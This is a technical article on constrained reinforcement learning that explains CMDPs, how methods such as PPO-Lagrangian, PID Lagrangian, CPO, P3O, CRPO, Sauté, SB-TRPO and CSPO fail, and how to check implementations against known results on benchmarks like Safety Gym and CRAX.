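# Testing safe reinforcement learning methods on known tasks before using them in new domains

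## Constrained reinforcement learning and what is being transferred

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment and, after each action, receives a number that measures its progress on a task. Training shifts it towards behaviour that earns higher numbers. Constrained reinforcement learning adds a second number, which measures harm or rule-breaking, and sets a limit that this number should not exceed on average. It is intended for uses where errors do damage, such as cars, power grids and robots that work near people.

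A new method is hard to judge in a situation like that. If the robot keeps hitting things, the cause may be the method, a programming error, badly chosen settings, or a task that no method could do safely. Experimenters can narrow this down by first running the method on tasks where they already know what a correct implementation should score. How strongly a good score on those tasks supports using the method elsewhere depends on exactly what they carry over.

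### A robot among hazards

One example is Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks that OpenAI released in 2019. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019) describes its simplest robot, which can turn and drive forwards or backwards across a flat floor. The robot has to reach a green circle, and when it gets there a new goal appears somewhere else. The hazards are also circles, scattered around the floor, and the robot can drive over them.

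The environment is the simulated floor, with its objects and physics. At every time step, the agent reads the robot's sensors and picks an action. Its policy is the rule that turns readings into actions, in practice a neural network. An episode is one run from a freshly shuffled layout, and lasts 1,000 steps in these experiments. The reward is a bonus for each goal reached plus a small amount for getting closer to one. The cost is 1 on any step that the robot spends inside a hazard and 0 otherwise.

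Since hazards do not slow the robot down, the quickest route often runs through them. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026), a newer and much faster benchmark with a similar task, plots single episodes of two trained policies. The policy trained with PPO, a standard method that ignores cost and so serves as the unconstrained baseline, drove straight through the hazards and reached 33 goals. The policy trained with CRPO, which switches to reducing cost whenever its cost estimate is over the limit, went round most of the hazards and still reached 31. These are single episodes of an easy task, and constraints can reduce reward much more. Across the 18 constrained Safety Gym tasks, a constrained version of PPO kept on average only about 24% of the reward that plain PPO earned.

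### The constrained problem

The usual formal statement is the constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP, which goes back to a 1999 book by Eitan Altman. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the current state and the chosen action. With a single cost, the problem is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} r_t\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} c_t\right] \le d.$$

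Here $\pi$ is the policy, $\tau$ is one episode produced by following it, and $d$ is the cost limit. The index $t$ counts time steps up to the last one, $T$, and $r_t$ and $c_t$ are the reward and the cost at step $t$. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over many episodes, which differ because the layouts vary and because the policy may choose partly at random. The goal is to find the policy with the highest average total reward among those whose average total cost per episode is at most $d$. Some versions multiply later rewards and costs by a discount factor $\gamma$ below 1, so that they count for less. A CMDP may also have several costs, each with its own limit.

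The CMDP, the field's default formulation, limits average cost, so a method can pass a test framed as a CMDP and still have episodes with very high cost. With $d = 25$, a robot that spends no time in hazards in four episodes and 125 steps in the fifth is exactly within the limit. A designer who finds that unacceptable needs a different constraint. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Gu, Yang and colleagues, 2022) lists a probabilistic one, under which the total cost must stay below a bound with at least a given probability. If 95% of episodes had to stay at or below 25, this robot would fail. The review also collects definitions of safety that don't involve average cost, such as never entering a state a human has labelled unsafe, or always being able to undo mistakes.

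A person chooses the cost limit $d$, which Ray and colleagues call "a human-selected hyperparameter". Safety Gym reports the costs but leaves the limit to whoever designs the system. In all their own experiments, Ray and colleagues set it to 25, which over 1,000 steps allows the robot to be in a hazard 2.5% of the time. Many later tests kept that number, but it is a convention rather than a finding about how much harm is tolerable. A limit that is too loose gives no protection, while Gu and colleagues warn that a limit of zero may ruin the reward. When Tomilin and colleagues trained one constrained method with limits of 15, 25 and 35, it adapted to each, but tightening the limit from 25 to 15 lost much more reward than loosening it from 25 to 35 gained.

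### Why a limit and not a fine

A simpler approach is to subtract a penalty from the reward on every unsafe step, so that the agent receives $r_t - \lambda c_t$ for some fixed weight $\lambda$, and use an ordinary reinforcement learning method. But $\lambda$ is hard to choose. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), the announcement that accompanied the benchmark, describes a self-driving car that earns money per trip and pays for each collision. If trips pay well enough, reckless driving is profitable, and nobody can tell from the size of the penalty how many collisions will result. With a constraint, the designer sets the acceptable collision rate, and the algorithm adjusts the penalty until the car meets it.

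A small invented example shows how bad the problem can get. Suppose an arena allows two sensible ways of driving. Cutting through hazards earns a reward of 20 at a cost of 60, and going round them earns 17 at a cost of 0. With a fine of $\lambda$ per unsafe step, cutting through scores $20 - 60\lambda$, which beats 17 whenever $\lambda$ is below 0.05. Any smaller fine therefore produces a cost of 60, and any larger one a cost of 0. If the limit on average cost is 25, the best permitted policy cuts through in about 42% of episodes, chosen at random, and goes round in the rest, for an average cost of 25 and an average reward of 18.25. No fine singles out this policy, because it ties with the other two at exactly 0.05 and scores below one of them at any other value.

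Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) argue in *Position* for constraints over fixed penalties across deep learning. They prove the same kind of failure in a simple problem, minimising $\cos x$ for $x$ between 0 and $\pi/2$ while keeping $\sin x$ at or below some $\epsilon$ between 0 and 1. The solution is $x = \arcsin \epsilon$, which lies between the ends of the interval. Replacing the constraint with a fixed penalty on $\sin x$ puts the solution at one end, whatever the weight.

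Even when a suitable weight exists, finding it takes trial and error, and each trial is a full training run. In an example that Ramirez and colleagues reproduce, the goal was to remove half of a neural network's parameters. A systematic search needed seven runs to find an acceptable weight, while a constrained method can do it in one.

A fixed penalty weight also transfers poorly between tasks. If all the rewards in the invented arena double, the break-even penalty doubles to 0.10, so a penalty of 0.07, which previously kept the robot out of hazards, no longer does. A limit of 25 unsafe steps doesn't depend on the scale of the rewards. The results in *CRAX* are consistent with this. A version of PPO that simply subtracts cost from reward stayed within the limit on seven of the eight easiest tasks, but on only three of eight at the middle level and two of eight at the hardest. PPO-Lagrangian,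 which adjusts the weight during training, stayed within the limit on seven of the eight easiest tasks and all sixteen harder ones. This reduced its reward, and it was the best safe method on only two of the 24 tasks.

*Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning by Verifying Task-Level Properties* (2023) uses a penalty in the reward on the grounds that constrained methods handle only certain kinds of constraint and do not work with algorithms that learn the values of actions without an explicit policy. Even Ramirez and colleagues would keep penalties for soft preferences, which have no meaningful threshold. Constrained methods also still need tuning. According to the *Lagrangian Methods* documentation page for OmniSafe, a software library for safe reinforcement learning, high settings for the adjustable weight's starting value and speed of adjustment can reduce reward, while low settings can let the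 agent break the limit.

A bad setting produces a different kind of mistake when the penalty weight is adjusted during training than when it is fixed. On a small classification task, Ramirez and colleagues tried the same 20 numbers as fixed weights and as adjustment speeds. None of the weights met the required level, while 15 of the speeds did. The task was not reinforcement learning, so these counts are weak evidence about it. But even a badly chosen speed leaves a stated limit that anyone can check the result against, which a fixed weight does not provide.

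### When the cost itself is wrong

All of this assumes that the cost function measures the right thing. Critics of constrained reinforcement learning object that somebody still has to write that function, and that people who write faulty reward functions will write faulty cost functions too. On this view, the method only moves the problem of specifying what we want from the reward function to the cost function. VentureBeat's *The limitations of AI safety tools* quotes a critic named Cook, who gives the example of a car that is told to avoid collisions and could satisfy the instruction while always driving two centimetres from other cars.

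Ray and colleagues answer that constraints are compatible with the main alternative, learning what people want from human judgements, because the techniques that learn a reward function from such data can also learn a cost function. They also conjecture that splitting instructions into dos and don'ts makes the don'ts easier to learn and reuse. For example, "do not physically strike a human" applies whatever a robot is building, while a reward for assembling one product is of little help with another.

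The reply is reasonable, but its second half is a conjecture, as they say themselves, and neither half deals with Cook's car. A learned cost can have gaps, just like a handwritten one. In the easier constrained version of Safety Gym's goal task, for example, there is a fragile vase on the floor, and hitting it adds no cost. A policy could break the vase in every episode and still be perfectly safe by the benchmark's measure. A benchmark tests whether a method keeps a given cost under a given limit, so whether the cost captures the harm has to be checked again in every new domain.

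### Safety while learning and safety afterwards

Calling an agent "safe" can mean that its final policy obeys the limit, or that the agent obeyed the limit throughout training. OpenAI illustrates the difference with a factory robot arm that flails at random at first because it has not learned anything yet. The arm could hit someone early in training even if its final policy is safe.

Final scores don't show whether a method exceeded its cost limit during training. In one *CRAX* task, a simulated humanoid runs under a speed limit. Tomilin and colleagues tracked four constrained methods on this task. All four finished within the cost limit, but three had exceeded it during training. One of the three, P3O, had exceeded the limit of 25 per episode by an average of more than 25.

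Which kind of safety matters depends on where the learning happens. If all training takes place in a simulator and the policy is then frozen, violations during training hurt nobody. If learning continues on the real machine, each violation can cause harm. Ray and colleagues expected learning on real systems to become more common, because people and very complex systems are hard to simulate. They also noted that standard methods are limited in this setting, because an agent that stores no past experience and has no model of its environment must keep encountering unsafe events to learn about them.

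### What moves to the new domain

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks and measurements for comparing methods. A baseline is a method that researchers run alongside the one they are testing so they can compare the scores, as with PPO above. Validation means gathering evidence that a method does what its users need for a stated purpose. A benchmark score may be part of that evidence but is not enough on its own.

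When people talk about "transferring" a method that did well on a benchmark, they may mean the algorithm, its hyperparameters or the trained policy.

Transferring the algorithm means reusing the update rule, and normally the code, to train a new policy from scratch in the new domain. Benchmark results are most helpful for this kind of transfer. If an implementation brings cost down to the limit on many different tasks, with rewards close to those that others have obtained, it probably has no serious error, and the same code will run in the new domain. Its performance there is much less certain, since Tomilin and colleagues found no method that was best on all their tasks.

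Benchmarks are less informative about hyperparameters, the settings the experimenter picks, such as learning rates. On a task where the robot pushes a block, Tomilin and colleagues lowered one hyperparameter, which limits how far a single update can move the policy, from 0.3 to 0.1. Rewards for three methods rose from between 25 and 34 to about 81, and they overtook a method that had scored higher. Settings that suit the benchmark may be just as unsuitable for the new domain, and finding better ones requires more training runs, which may involve further constraint violations.

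Moving to a new task also requires deciding whether to keep the limit $d$. Ramirez and colleagues argue that limits carry over between tasks more naturally than penalty weights do, and the doubled rewards above support this. But a limit of 25 unsafe steps allows 2.5% of a 1,000-step episode to be unsafe and 12.5% of a 200-step one. A limit can also be so loose in a new task that it has no effect. On two of the easiest tasks in *CRAX*, even plain PPO ended up with a cost below 25, so a method could satisfy the constraint there without doing anything to reduce cost.

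A trained policy is the hardest of these to trust in a new domain. Sometimes it cannot be transferred because the network does not fit the new robot. In *CRAX*, the point robot's policy takes 62 inputs and produces 2 outputs, while the four-legged robot's takes 27 and produces 8. Where a policy does fit, its benchmark cost is an average over that benchmark's layouts, sensors and physics. Safety Gym shuffles its layouts every episode, which gives some reason to trust a policy on a new arrangement of the same hazards, but much less reason to trust it on moving hazards if none moved in training.

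Ray and colleagues proposed studying two versions of the problem. In one, the task stays the same and the safety requirements change, and the worry is how fast the agent adapts. In the other, the requirements stay the same and the task changes, and the worry is that the agent forgets how to behave safely while learning the new task.

An experiment in *CRAX* comes close to the case where the requirements change. Tomilin and colleagues trained a policy with plain PPO on the hardest level of a task, then switched to constrained methods for the second half of training. The environment stayed the same, and only the constraint was new. This helped on a walking task, because agents trained with the constraint from the beginning had become too cautious to use the cost they were allowed. On a task with a reaching arm, all but one of the constrained methods finished over the limit.

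## The main methods and how each can fail

Nearly all constrained methods run the same loop. The agent plays a batch of episodes with its current policy, and the program averages the reward and the cost over the batch. The program then adjusts the policy network's weights slightly to make actions that did better than usual more likely. PPO keeps each adjustment small by clipping, which means that once an action's probability has moved by a set proportion, moving it further doesn't improve the training objective.

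Constrained methods differ in how they use the cost in this adjustment. Each tends to fail in its own way, so a tester who knows these patterns can often tell from the training curves whether a problem is the method's usual weakness or a programming error.

### Lagrangian methods

Let $J_R(\theta)$ and $J_C(\theta)$ be the average total reward and cost per episode when the policy network has weights $\theta$. PPO-Lagrangian, one of the methods that Ray and colleagues ran in Safety Gym, works on the problem

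$$\max_{\theta}\;\min_{\lambda \ge 0}\; J_R(\theta) - \lambda\,\bigl(J_C(\theta) - d\bigr).$$

The Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ is the weight on cost. If a policy's cost is above the limit $d$, raising $\lambda$ lowers the expression without bound, so such a policy can't be the solution. If its cost is below $d$, the minimum is at $\lambda = 0$ and only the reward remains. The solution is therefore the policy with the highest reward within the cost limit.

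In practice, the program alternates between two small steps. It adjusts the policy to raise $J_R - \lambda J_C$ with $\lambda$ fixed, and it adjusts the multiplier by

$$\lambda_{k+1} = \max\bigl(0,\; \lambda_k + \eta\,(J_C(\theta_k) - d)\bigr),$$

where $\eta$ is a step size. Suppose $d = 25$, $\eta = 0.01$ and $\lambda$ starts at 0, and four successive episodes cost 60, 40, 20 and 10. (A real program would use batch averages.)

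| Cost | Cost minus limit | Change in $\lambda$ | New $\lambda$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | +35 | +0.35 | 0.35 |
| 40 | +15 | +0.15 | 0.50 |
| 20 | −5 | −0.05 | 0.45 |
| 10 | −15 | −0.15 | 0.30 |

At the second reading, cost has fallen by a third but is still above the limit of 25, so the multiplier keeps rising. When cost reaches 10, the multiplier is 0.30, almost as high as it was just after the cost of 60. Two more readings of 10 would bring it to zero. Until then, the agent gives up reward to be safer than the limit requires. Once the multiplier reaches zero, the agent is no longer penalized for cost, so cost climbs again.

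One sign that a Lagrangian method is failing is a cost curve that overshoots the limit and then swings around it, with the multiplier swinging a little later. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) reports oscillation, or overshoot that was slow to settle, in most of the Safety Gym environments tested. Stooke and colleagues point out that the multiplier is a running total of past excesses over the limit, which control engineers call integral control. A badly tuned integral controller typically lags a quarter of a cycle behind the thing it controls.

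The invented arena from the previous section shows an extreme case. Cutting through hazards earned 20 at a cost of 60, going round them earned 17 at no cost, and the two tied at a penalty of 0.05. Suppose the agent always switches at once to whichever is better under the current multiplier. With the same limit and step size, it cuts through once, which raises $\lambda$ to 0.35. It then goes round twice while $\lambda$ drops to 0.10 and then 0, and the cycle starts again. The average cost over the run is 20, which is within the limit, but a third of the policies have a cost of 60. Real networks change more gradually, but the last policy's score can still depend on when training stopped, so a test should cover a long stretch of the curve.

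Raising the step size $\eta$ makes the multiplier respond faster. When Stooke and colleagues did this, the swings became smaller and quicker and finally disappeared, but reward suffered because the multiplier jumped between extremes. A very small step size can allow many violations before the penalty takes full effect, but proofs that Lagrangian methods converge have relied on the multiplier changing more slowly than the policy.

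Overshoot can also appear late in training. In *Constrained Policy Optimization*, Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) used a multiplier of this kind to train a simulated four-legged robot, rewarding it for running in a circle and penalizing it for leaving a safe zone. The robot stayed roughly within the limit until about iteration 350, when it learned to run and its violations spiked, so a shorter test would have missed the problem. The researchers also tried starting the multiplier at 1,000 with simpler robots. This kept violations within the limit but could reduce reward substantially.

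The right multiplier settings, like the right fixed penalty, depend on the scale of the rewards. If all rewards become ten times larger, the multiplier's starting value and step size must too, or the learning curve changes. Stooke and colleagues scaled the rewards of one Safety Gym task by 0.1, 1 and 10 and got very different curves. When they rescaled the cost part of each policy update to match the size of the reward part, the three curves nearly coincided.

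### Proportional and derivative terms

Stooke and colleagues' remedy for the lag is the PID controller, a standard tool of control engineering. The letters stand for proportional, integral and derivative. Writing $J_k$ for the average cost of batch $k$, they replace the multiplier update with

$$I_k = \max(0,\; I_{k-1} + J_k - d),$$

$$\lambda_k = \max\bigl(0,\; K_P (J_k - d) + K_I I_k + K_D \max(0,\; J_k - J_{k-1})\bigr).$$

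The three constants $K_P$, $K_I$ and $K_D$ are settings. With $K_P = K_D = 0$, this is the ordinary Lagrangian update.

The proportional term depends on the current excess instead of the accumulated one. With $K_P = K_I = 0.01$ and $K_D = 0$, the costs 60, 40, 20 and 10 now give multipliers of 0.70, 0.65, 0.40 and 0.15, so the penalty falls as soon as the cost does. In a real run, the stronger early penalty would also change the agent's behaviour and therefore the costs.

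The derivative term reacts to increases in cost even below the limit. Suppose the cost next rises from 10 to 20, which is still within the limit. Without a derivative term, $\lambda$ would be 0.20. With $K_D = 0.01$ it is 0.30, so the agent faces a larger penalty before it crosses the limit. The term counts only increases, so it never slows a fall in cost.

On a task where a simulated robot dog presses buttons, the proportional term damped the swings at each of four cost limits from 50 to 200. The derivative term removed overshoot that remained with the proportional and integral terms alone. Across four tasks, adding the proportional term reduced the total excess cost over training for every value of $K_I$ below 0.1. This makes $K_I$ easier to choose, which matters if nobody has time to retune it in a new domain.

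Other researchers have not always seen the benefit. *Saute RL* (2022) compares the PID version with TRPO-Lagrangian, which uses the ordinary multiplier and an older relative of PPO, and reports no significant difference even after considerable tuning. On a task with a wheeled robot, average cost was 13.7 for the PID version and 16.7 for TRPO-Lagrangian. But the worst 1% of episodes cost at least 83 with PID and at least 64 with TRPO-Lagrangian. This is not surprising, since the controller receives only the average cost of each batch and can steady that average while costs still vary widely among the episodes within a batch.

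A tester should plot the multiplier as well as the cost. If the cost curve is smooth but the multiplier jumps up and down with every batch, the proportional or derivative setting is probably amplifying noise. Stooke and colleagues smoothed both terms for this reason.

### Constrained Policy Optimization

Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) does without a running multiplier. At each update it works out afresh how far the policy can move without breaking the limit. The ideal update is

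$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\bigl[A_R(s,a)\bigr] \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi_k) + \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[A_C(s,a)\bigr] \le d, \qquad D(\pi, \pi_k) \le \delta.$$

The advantage $A_R(s,a)$ is how much more reward action $a$ brings in state $s$ than the current policy $\pi_k$ gets there on average, and $A_C$ is the same for cost. The objective and the first constraint average these advantages over the states that $\pi_k$ visits and the actions that the new policy $\pi$ would choose there. The left side of the first constraint is therefore a prediction of the new policy's cost from data that the old one collected. This prediction is reliable only if the two policies are similar, so the last constraint keeps $\pi$ inside a "trust region", where $D$ measures how much the action probabilities have changed and $\delta$ is the largest change allowed.

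Solving this exactly is impractical for a network with thousands of weights, so Achiam and colleagues replace the reward and the cost with straight-line approximations. Let $x$ be the change in the weights, $g$ and $b$ the gradients of reward and cost, $c = J_C(\pi_k) - d$ the current excess, and $H$ a matrix that converts a change in weights into a change in behaviour. The problem becomes

$$\max_x\; g^\top x \quad \text{subject to} \quad c + b^\top x \le 0, \qquad \tfrac{1}{2}\,x^\top H x \le \delta.$$

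If some step satisfies both conditions, CPO computes the best one. A line search then shortens it until the estimated constraints hold on the collected data. If no step does, CPO ignores reward for that update and takes the step that lowers cost fastest,

$$x = -\sqrt{\frac{2\delta}{b^\top H^{-1} b}}\; H^{-1} b.$$

For example, suppose the limit is 25 and no step inside the trust region can lower predicted cost by more than 20. If the current cost is 60, CPO can't reach the limit in one step, so it takes a step aimed only at reducing cost. If the current cost is 40, it can reach the limit, so it searches for the step that gives the most reward while bringing predicted cost to 25 or below.

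Achiam and colleagues prove that the ideal update, before the straight-line approximation, can exceed the limit by at most

$$\frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

where $\epsilon$ is the largest average cost advantage of the new policy in any state. This sounds reassuring, but the numbers are loose. With $\delta = 0.01$, $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\epsilon$ as small as 0.1, the bound allows an excess of 140. If an unsafe step costs 1, no policy can have a discounted cost above 100, so in this case the guarantee rules nothing out. The practical algorithm adds errors from the straight-line approximation and from limited data.

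In the original experiments, CPO did much better than the bound guarantees, following the limit almost exactly in the two simplest environments and approximately in the rest. In Safety Gym, however, Ray and colleagues found that CPO exceeded the limit on virtually every task, while Lagrangian methods mostly met it. They blame approximation errors and infer that their tasks are harder than the original ones.

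The two studies also used different versions of CPO. In most of their tasks, Achiam and colleagues added a safety margin by counting the predicted probability of soon entering an unsafe state against the agent. Ray and colleagues left that predictor out. The omission probably doesn't fully explain the difference in results, since CPO came close to the limit without the margin in the original tests too. But someone who takes CPO from a library should check which version it is.

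Approximation error can show up as a cost curve that settles above the limit. In *CSPO*, Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026) ran CPO on a navigation task with a cost limit of 25, and its cost near the end of training was 26.9 ± 0.6. Such a steady excess suggests that the predictions are biased, which a tester can confirm by logging each update's predicted cost alongside the cost of the next batch. Once CPO is over the limit, it relies on its cost-reducing steps to get back, and *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space* (2020) warns that these may not always work well.

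### Penalties, projection, switching and budgets

P3O, which *Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) introduces, penalises only the part of the cost that exceeds the limit. Leaving aside the clipping that it borrows from PPO, it maximises

$$J_R(\theta) - \kappa\,\max\bigl(0,\; J_C(\theta) - d\bigr).$$

This penalty has an advantage over a fixed fine on all cost because it is zero up to the limit and then rises steeply. In the invented arena, no fine could produce the best permitted policy, which cuts through hazards in about 42% of episodes. This penalty produces that policy for any $\kappa$ above 0.05, because cutting through more often is a net gain while cost is below 25 and a net loss beyond that.

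If $\kappa$ is below 0.05, however, the agent cuts through every time and cost settles at 60. One sign that $\kappa$ is too small is therefore a cost that settles above the limit but drops when the tester raises $\kappa$. Belouadah and colleagues note that a very large $\kappa$ can magnify errors in the estimated gradient, so it isn't a safe default either.

Accounts of P3O also differ on how $\kappa$ changes during training. *SB-TRPO* (Wagner, Kanwar and Ong, 2025) describes a coefficient that rises steadily to a fixed maximum, while Tomilin and colleagues describe one that rises when the agent breaks the limit. Either version can start with a weak penalty and allow early violations, so a test report should give the schedule for $\kappa$ as well as the method's name.

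FOCOPS, the method of *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space*, starts from almost the same problem as CPO but solves it in two stages. It first finds the best action probabilities for each state as if the policy could be any function. It then trains the network to approximate that policy using only ordinary gradients, so it doesn't need the matrix $H$.

FOCOPS is weakest in its second stage, because if the network imitates the ideal policy imperfectly, its cost will differ from the one FOCOPS calculated. Belouadah and colleagues add that projecting a policy in this way may not lead to the best solution of the original problem. On two navigation tasks in their tests, FOCOPS finished at a cost of about 31, above the limit of 25. To find the cause, a tester can measure how far the network is from its target after each update. A large gap suggests an imitation problem, while a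 small gap with a high cost suggests poor cost estimates.

CRPO switches between steps that increase reward and steps that reduce cost, depending on whether the estimated cost is over the limit. With costs of 60, 40, 20 and 10, where only the first two are over the limit, it would take two cost steps and then two reward steps. It has no accumulated multiplier that must come back down, and *CRPO* (2020) stresses that there is no multiplier to tune either. Both kinds of step can use any standard policy update.

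But CRPO takes the same kind of step at a cost of 26 as at 60, and near the limit a noisy estimate can make it switch back and forth between reducing cost and increasing reward. On a task where violations are hard to eliminate, almost every step goes toward reducing cost and the agent hardly learns the task, a problem that Wagner and colleagues also raise. This is happening if the fraction of updates spent on cost is close to 1 and reward is flat.

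Sauté changes the agent's input instead of the update. It adds the remaining safety budget to what the agent observes. Ignoring discounting, the budget starts at $d$ and each step's cost reduces it:

$$b_0 = d, \qquad b_{t+1} = b_t - c_t.$$

Once the budget runs out, the agent receives a poor reward for every further step. An ordinary method such as PPO can then train the agent to act more cautiously as the budget shrinks, without a multiplier.

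Sauté targets the cost of each episode, which is stricter than the CMDP's limit on average cost. In the arena, a policy that cuts through even occasionally has episodes costing 60, so Sauté should always go round and earn 17 instead of 18.25. Its symptom is therefore cost far below the limit and some lost reward. On the wheeled-robot task in *Saute RL*, its average cost was only 0.22, and it earned slightly less reward than most of the other methods. At least 99% of episodes had no cost, so the rest must have averaged about 22 or more. A test should therefore still look at the worst episodes. A new system that reuses a Sauté policy must also track the budget and pass it to the network, which needs it as an input.

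### Which failures newer designs target

SB-TRPO (December 2025) is for tasks where no violation is acceptable, so the cost limit $d$ is 0. Older methods do badly on these tasks. In a Lagrangian method, the multiplier falls only when cost is below $d$, which can't happen here because cost is never negative. Every violation during training therefore raises the penalty permanently, and the agent may end up too cautious to do its job.

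When $d = 0$, CPO is over the limit whenever any cost remains, so it may spend most of training on steps that ignore reward. In a two-state example from Wagner and colleagues, the agent can move from the first state to a second, where one action is unsafe and another is harmless. The best policy always moves to the second state and takes the harmless action. CPO cannot reach this policy from a starting policy that sometimes takes each action, because it never makes the agent more likely to move to the second state while the agent might still take the unsafe action there. If the agent starts out moving to the second state half the time, it can never earn more than half the best reward. A tester would see very low cost and a reward curve that stopped rising early.

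SB-TRPO requires only part of the possible cost reduction at each update:

$$\max_{\pi}\; J_R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) \le J_C(\pi_k) - \beta\,\bigl(J_C(\pi_k) - c_k^*\bigr), \qquad D(\pi_k, \pi) \le \delta.$$

Here $c_k^*$ is the lowest cost reachable inside the trust region, and $\beta$, the safety bias, lies between 0 and 1. If the current cost is 60, the lowest reachable cost is 40 and $\beta$ is 0.7, the update must reduce cost by 14 and can otherwise increase reward. With $\beta = 1$, the method is the same as CPO.

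The practical version computes the best step for reward and the best step for cost, then mixes them. Suppose cost must fall by 14, and the reward step would raise it by 4 while the cost step would lower it by 20. Weighting the reward step by 0.25 and the cost step by 0.75 gives exactly the required reduction, since $0.25 \times 4 - 0.75 \times 20 = -14$.

For small problems in which every update is solved exactly, Wagner and colleagues prove that any $\beta$ below 1 leads to the lowest possible cost and to the best reward available at that cost. For neural networks, they prove only that a small enough step lowers cost, and that it also avoids losing reward if the pure cost step does not itself reduce reward. They also assume training happens in simulation or another controlled setting, so SB-TRPO does not address violations during learning on a real machine.

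CSPO (June 2026) addresses the delay in the Lagrangian multiplier. It keeps the ordinary multiplier but adds a correction that acts immediately whenever cost is over the limit. The effective weight on cost is

$$\lambda_{\text{eff}} = \lambda + \alpha\, w\,\max\bigl(0,\; J_C - d\bigr), \qquad w = \frac{1}{\lVert \nabla J_C \rVert^2 + \varepsilon},$$

where $\nabla J_C$ is the gradient of cost with respect to the network's weights, $\alpha$ is a setting between 0 and 1, and $\varepsilon$ is a small number that prevents division by zero. In this algorithm the multiplier changes only after the policy does. With the costs from the earlier trace, an ordinary multiplier would therefore add no penalty to the first update, when cost is 60. If $\alpha w$ is 0.01, the correction supplies 0.35 at once. At the second update it adds 0.15 to the multiplier, and once cost is below 25 it disappears.

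The factor $w$ adapts the correction to the steepness of the cost. It is small where a small change in the weights has a large effect on cost, which helps to avoid overshoot, and large where the cost hardly changes. Older Lagrangian methods penalise the same excess equally in both cases.

However, the correction can only add penalty, so a multiplier that has already built up still falls at its usual pace. CSPO therefore reduces excess caution only indirectly, by ending violations sooner. Small violations can also persist, because Belouadah and colleagues' proof that cost decreases applies only when the excess is above a threshold, which grows as $\alpha$ shrinks.

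Their experiments support the main claim, since cost swung less than with the older Lagrangian methods and returned to the limit sooner. On one running task, however, several other methods earned more reward within the limit. They ran these comparisons themselves, with five seeds per task. They used $\alpha = 0.85$ for running tasks and 0.3 for navigation, so a new domain may need its own value. To avoid this tuning, they propose setting $\alpha$ to the excess cost divided by the limit, capped at 1.

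CSPO also needs a good estimate of the cost gradient, which Belouadah and colleagues acknowledge is harder to get when costs are rare or change abruptly. If a batch contains almost no collisions, the estimated gradient may be close to zero and $w$ very large, which is presumably why their implementation clips and smooths $w$. A task with rare collisions is therefore a good place to test CSPO before using it on a machine that seldom crashes.

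## What counts as a known result

A tester can interpret symptoms like these more confidently after working out the right outcome. Suppose a run settles at a reward of 15 and a cost of 24, just under the limit. The method works if the best possible reward is 15.2, but if the best possible reward is 30, something is wrong that the cost curve doesn't show.

A known result is a score that a correct implementation should reproduce. The strongest kind is an exact answer, which the tester calculates without reinforcement learning. It can expose mistakes in an algorithm's logic, such as a multiplier that moves in the wrong direction. Reference points, which are weaker, are the scores of very simple policies or of an ordinary method that ignores cost. They show whether a task can be learned, whether its limit binds and whether an agent has learned anything. The weakest kind is a reproduced score,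 where two separately written programs reach about the same number on the same task. Comparing programs this way can expose serious coding errors on tasks that are too large to solve exactly, but the other program may be wrong too.

### Exact answers by linear programming

A linear program maximises a weighted sum of unknown numbers while keeping other weighted sums within limits, and standard software can solve it exactly. A small CMDP can be written this way if the unknowns are frequencies instead of action probabilities. Let $q(s,a)$ be the expected number of times per episode that the agent is in state $s$ and takes action $a$, with later visits discounted by $\gamma$. The program is

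$$\max_{q \ge 0}\; \sum_{s,a} q(s,a)\,r(s,a) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{s,a} q(s,a)\,c(s,a) \le d,$$

$$\sum_{a} q(s',a) = \rho(s') + \gamma \sum_{s,a} P(s' \mid s,a)\,q(s,a) \quad \text{for every state } s'.$$

Here $\rho(s')$ is the probability that an episode starts in $s'$, and $P(s' \mid s,a)$ is the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads there. The first line adds up reward and cost over everything the agent does. The second line is bookkeeping, since the agent can act in a state only as often as it starts or arrives there. The best policy follows from the solution:

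$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{q(s,a)}{\sum_{a'} q(s,a')}.$$

The method goes back to Altman's book. It requires knowing every transition probability and has one unknown for each state-action pair, so it suits only small tasks. *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (Lu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses a cliff-walking grid with 21 states and four actions, which would need 84 unknowns. Splitting each of the *CRAX* point robot's 62 inputs into just ten levels would give $10^{62}$ states.

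The tester can also get the program itself wrong. *Achieving Instance-dependent Sample Complexity for Constrained Markov Decision Process* (2024) multiplies every frequency by $1-\gamma$ so they add up to 1. With $\gamma = 0.99$, this divides the total cost by 100, so a limit of 25 has to become 0.25. If the tester leaves it at 25 and no step costs more than 1, the limit never binds, and the supposed exact answer is the unconstrained optimum. For limits on undiscounted cost per episode, like the one in the Safety Gym experiments, the right version is in *A Sample-Efficient Algorithm for Episodic Finite-Horizon MDP with Constraints* (2020), which counts visits separately for each time step.

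### A one-step example

The smallest useful case has one state and one decision. Action A earns a reward of 10 at a cost of 50, action B earns 4 at a cost of 0, and the limit $d$ is 25. If $p$ is the probability of choosing A, the linear program shrinks to

$$\max_{0 \le p \le 1}\; 10p + 4(1-p) \quad \text{subject to} \quad 50p \le 25.$$

Reward rises with $p$, so the best choice is the largest $p$ that the limit allows, which is one half. The average reward is then 7 and the average cost is 25. A's reward is 6 higher than B's and its cost is 50 higher, so a multiplier of $6/50 = 0.12$ makes the two equally good. The multiplier is also the change in average reward per unit change in the limit. Raising $d$ from 25 to 26 allows $p = 0.52$, which increases the reward by exactly 0.12.

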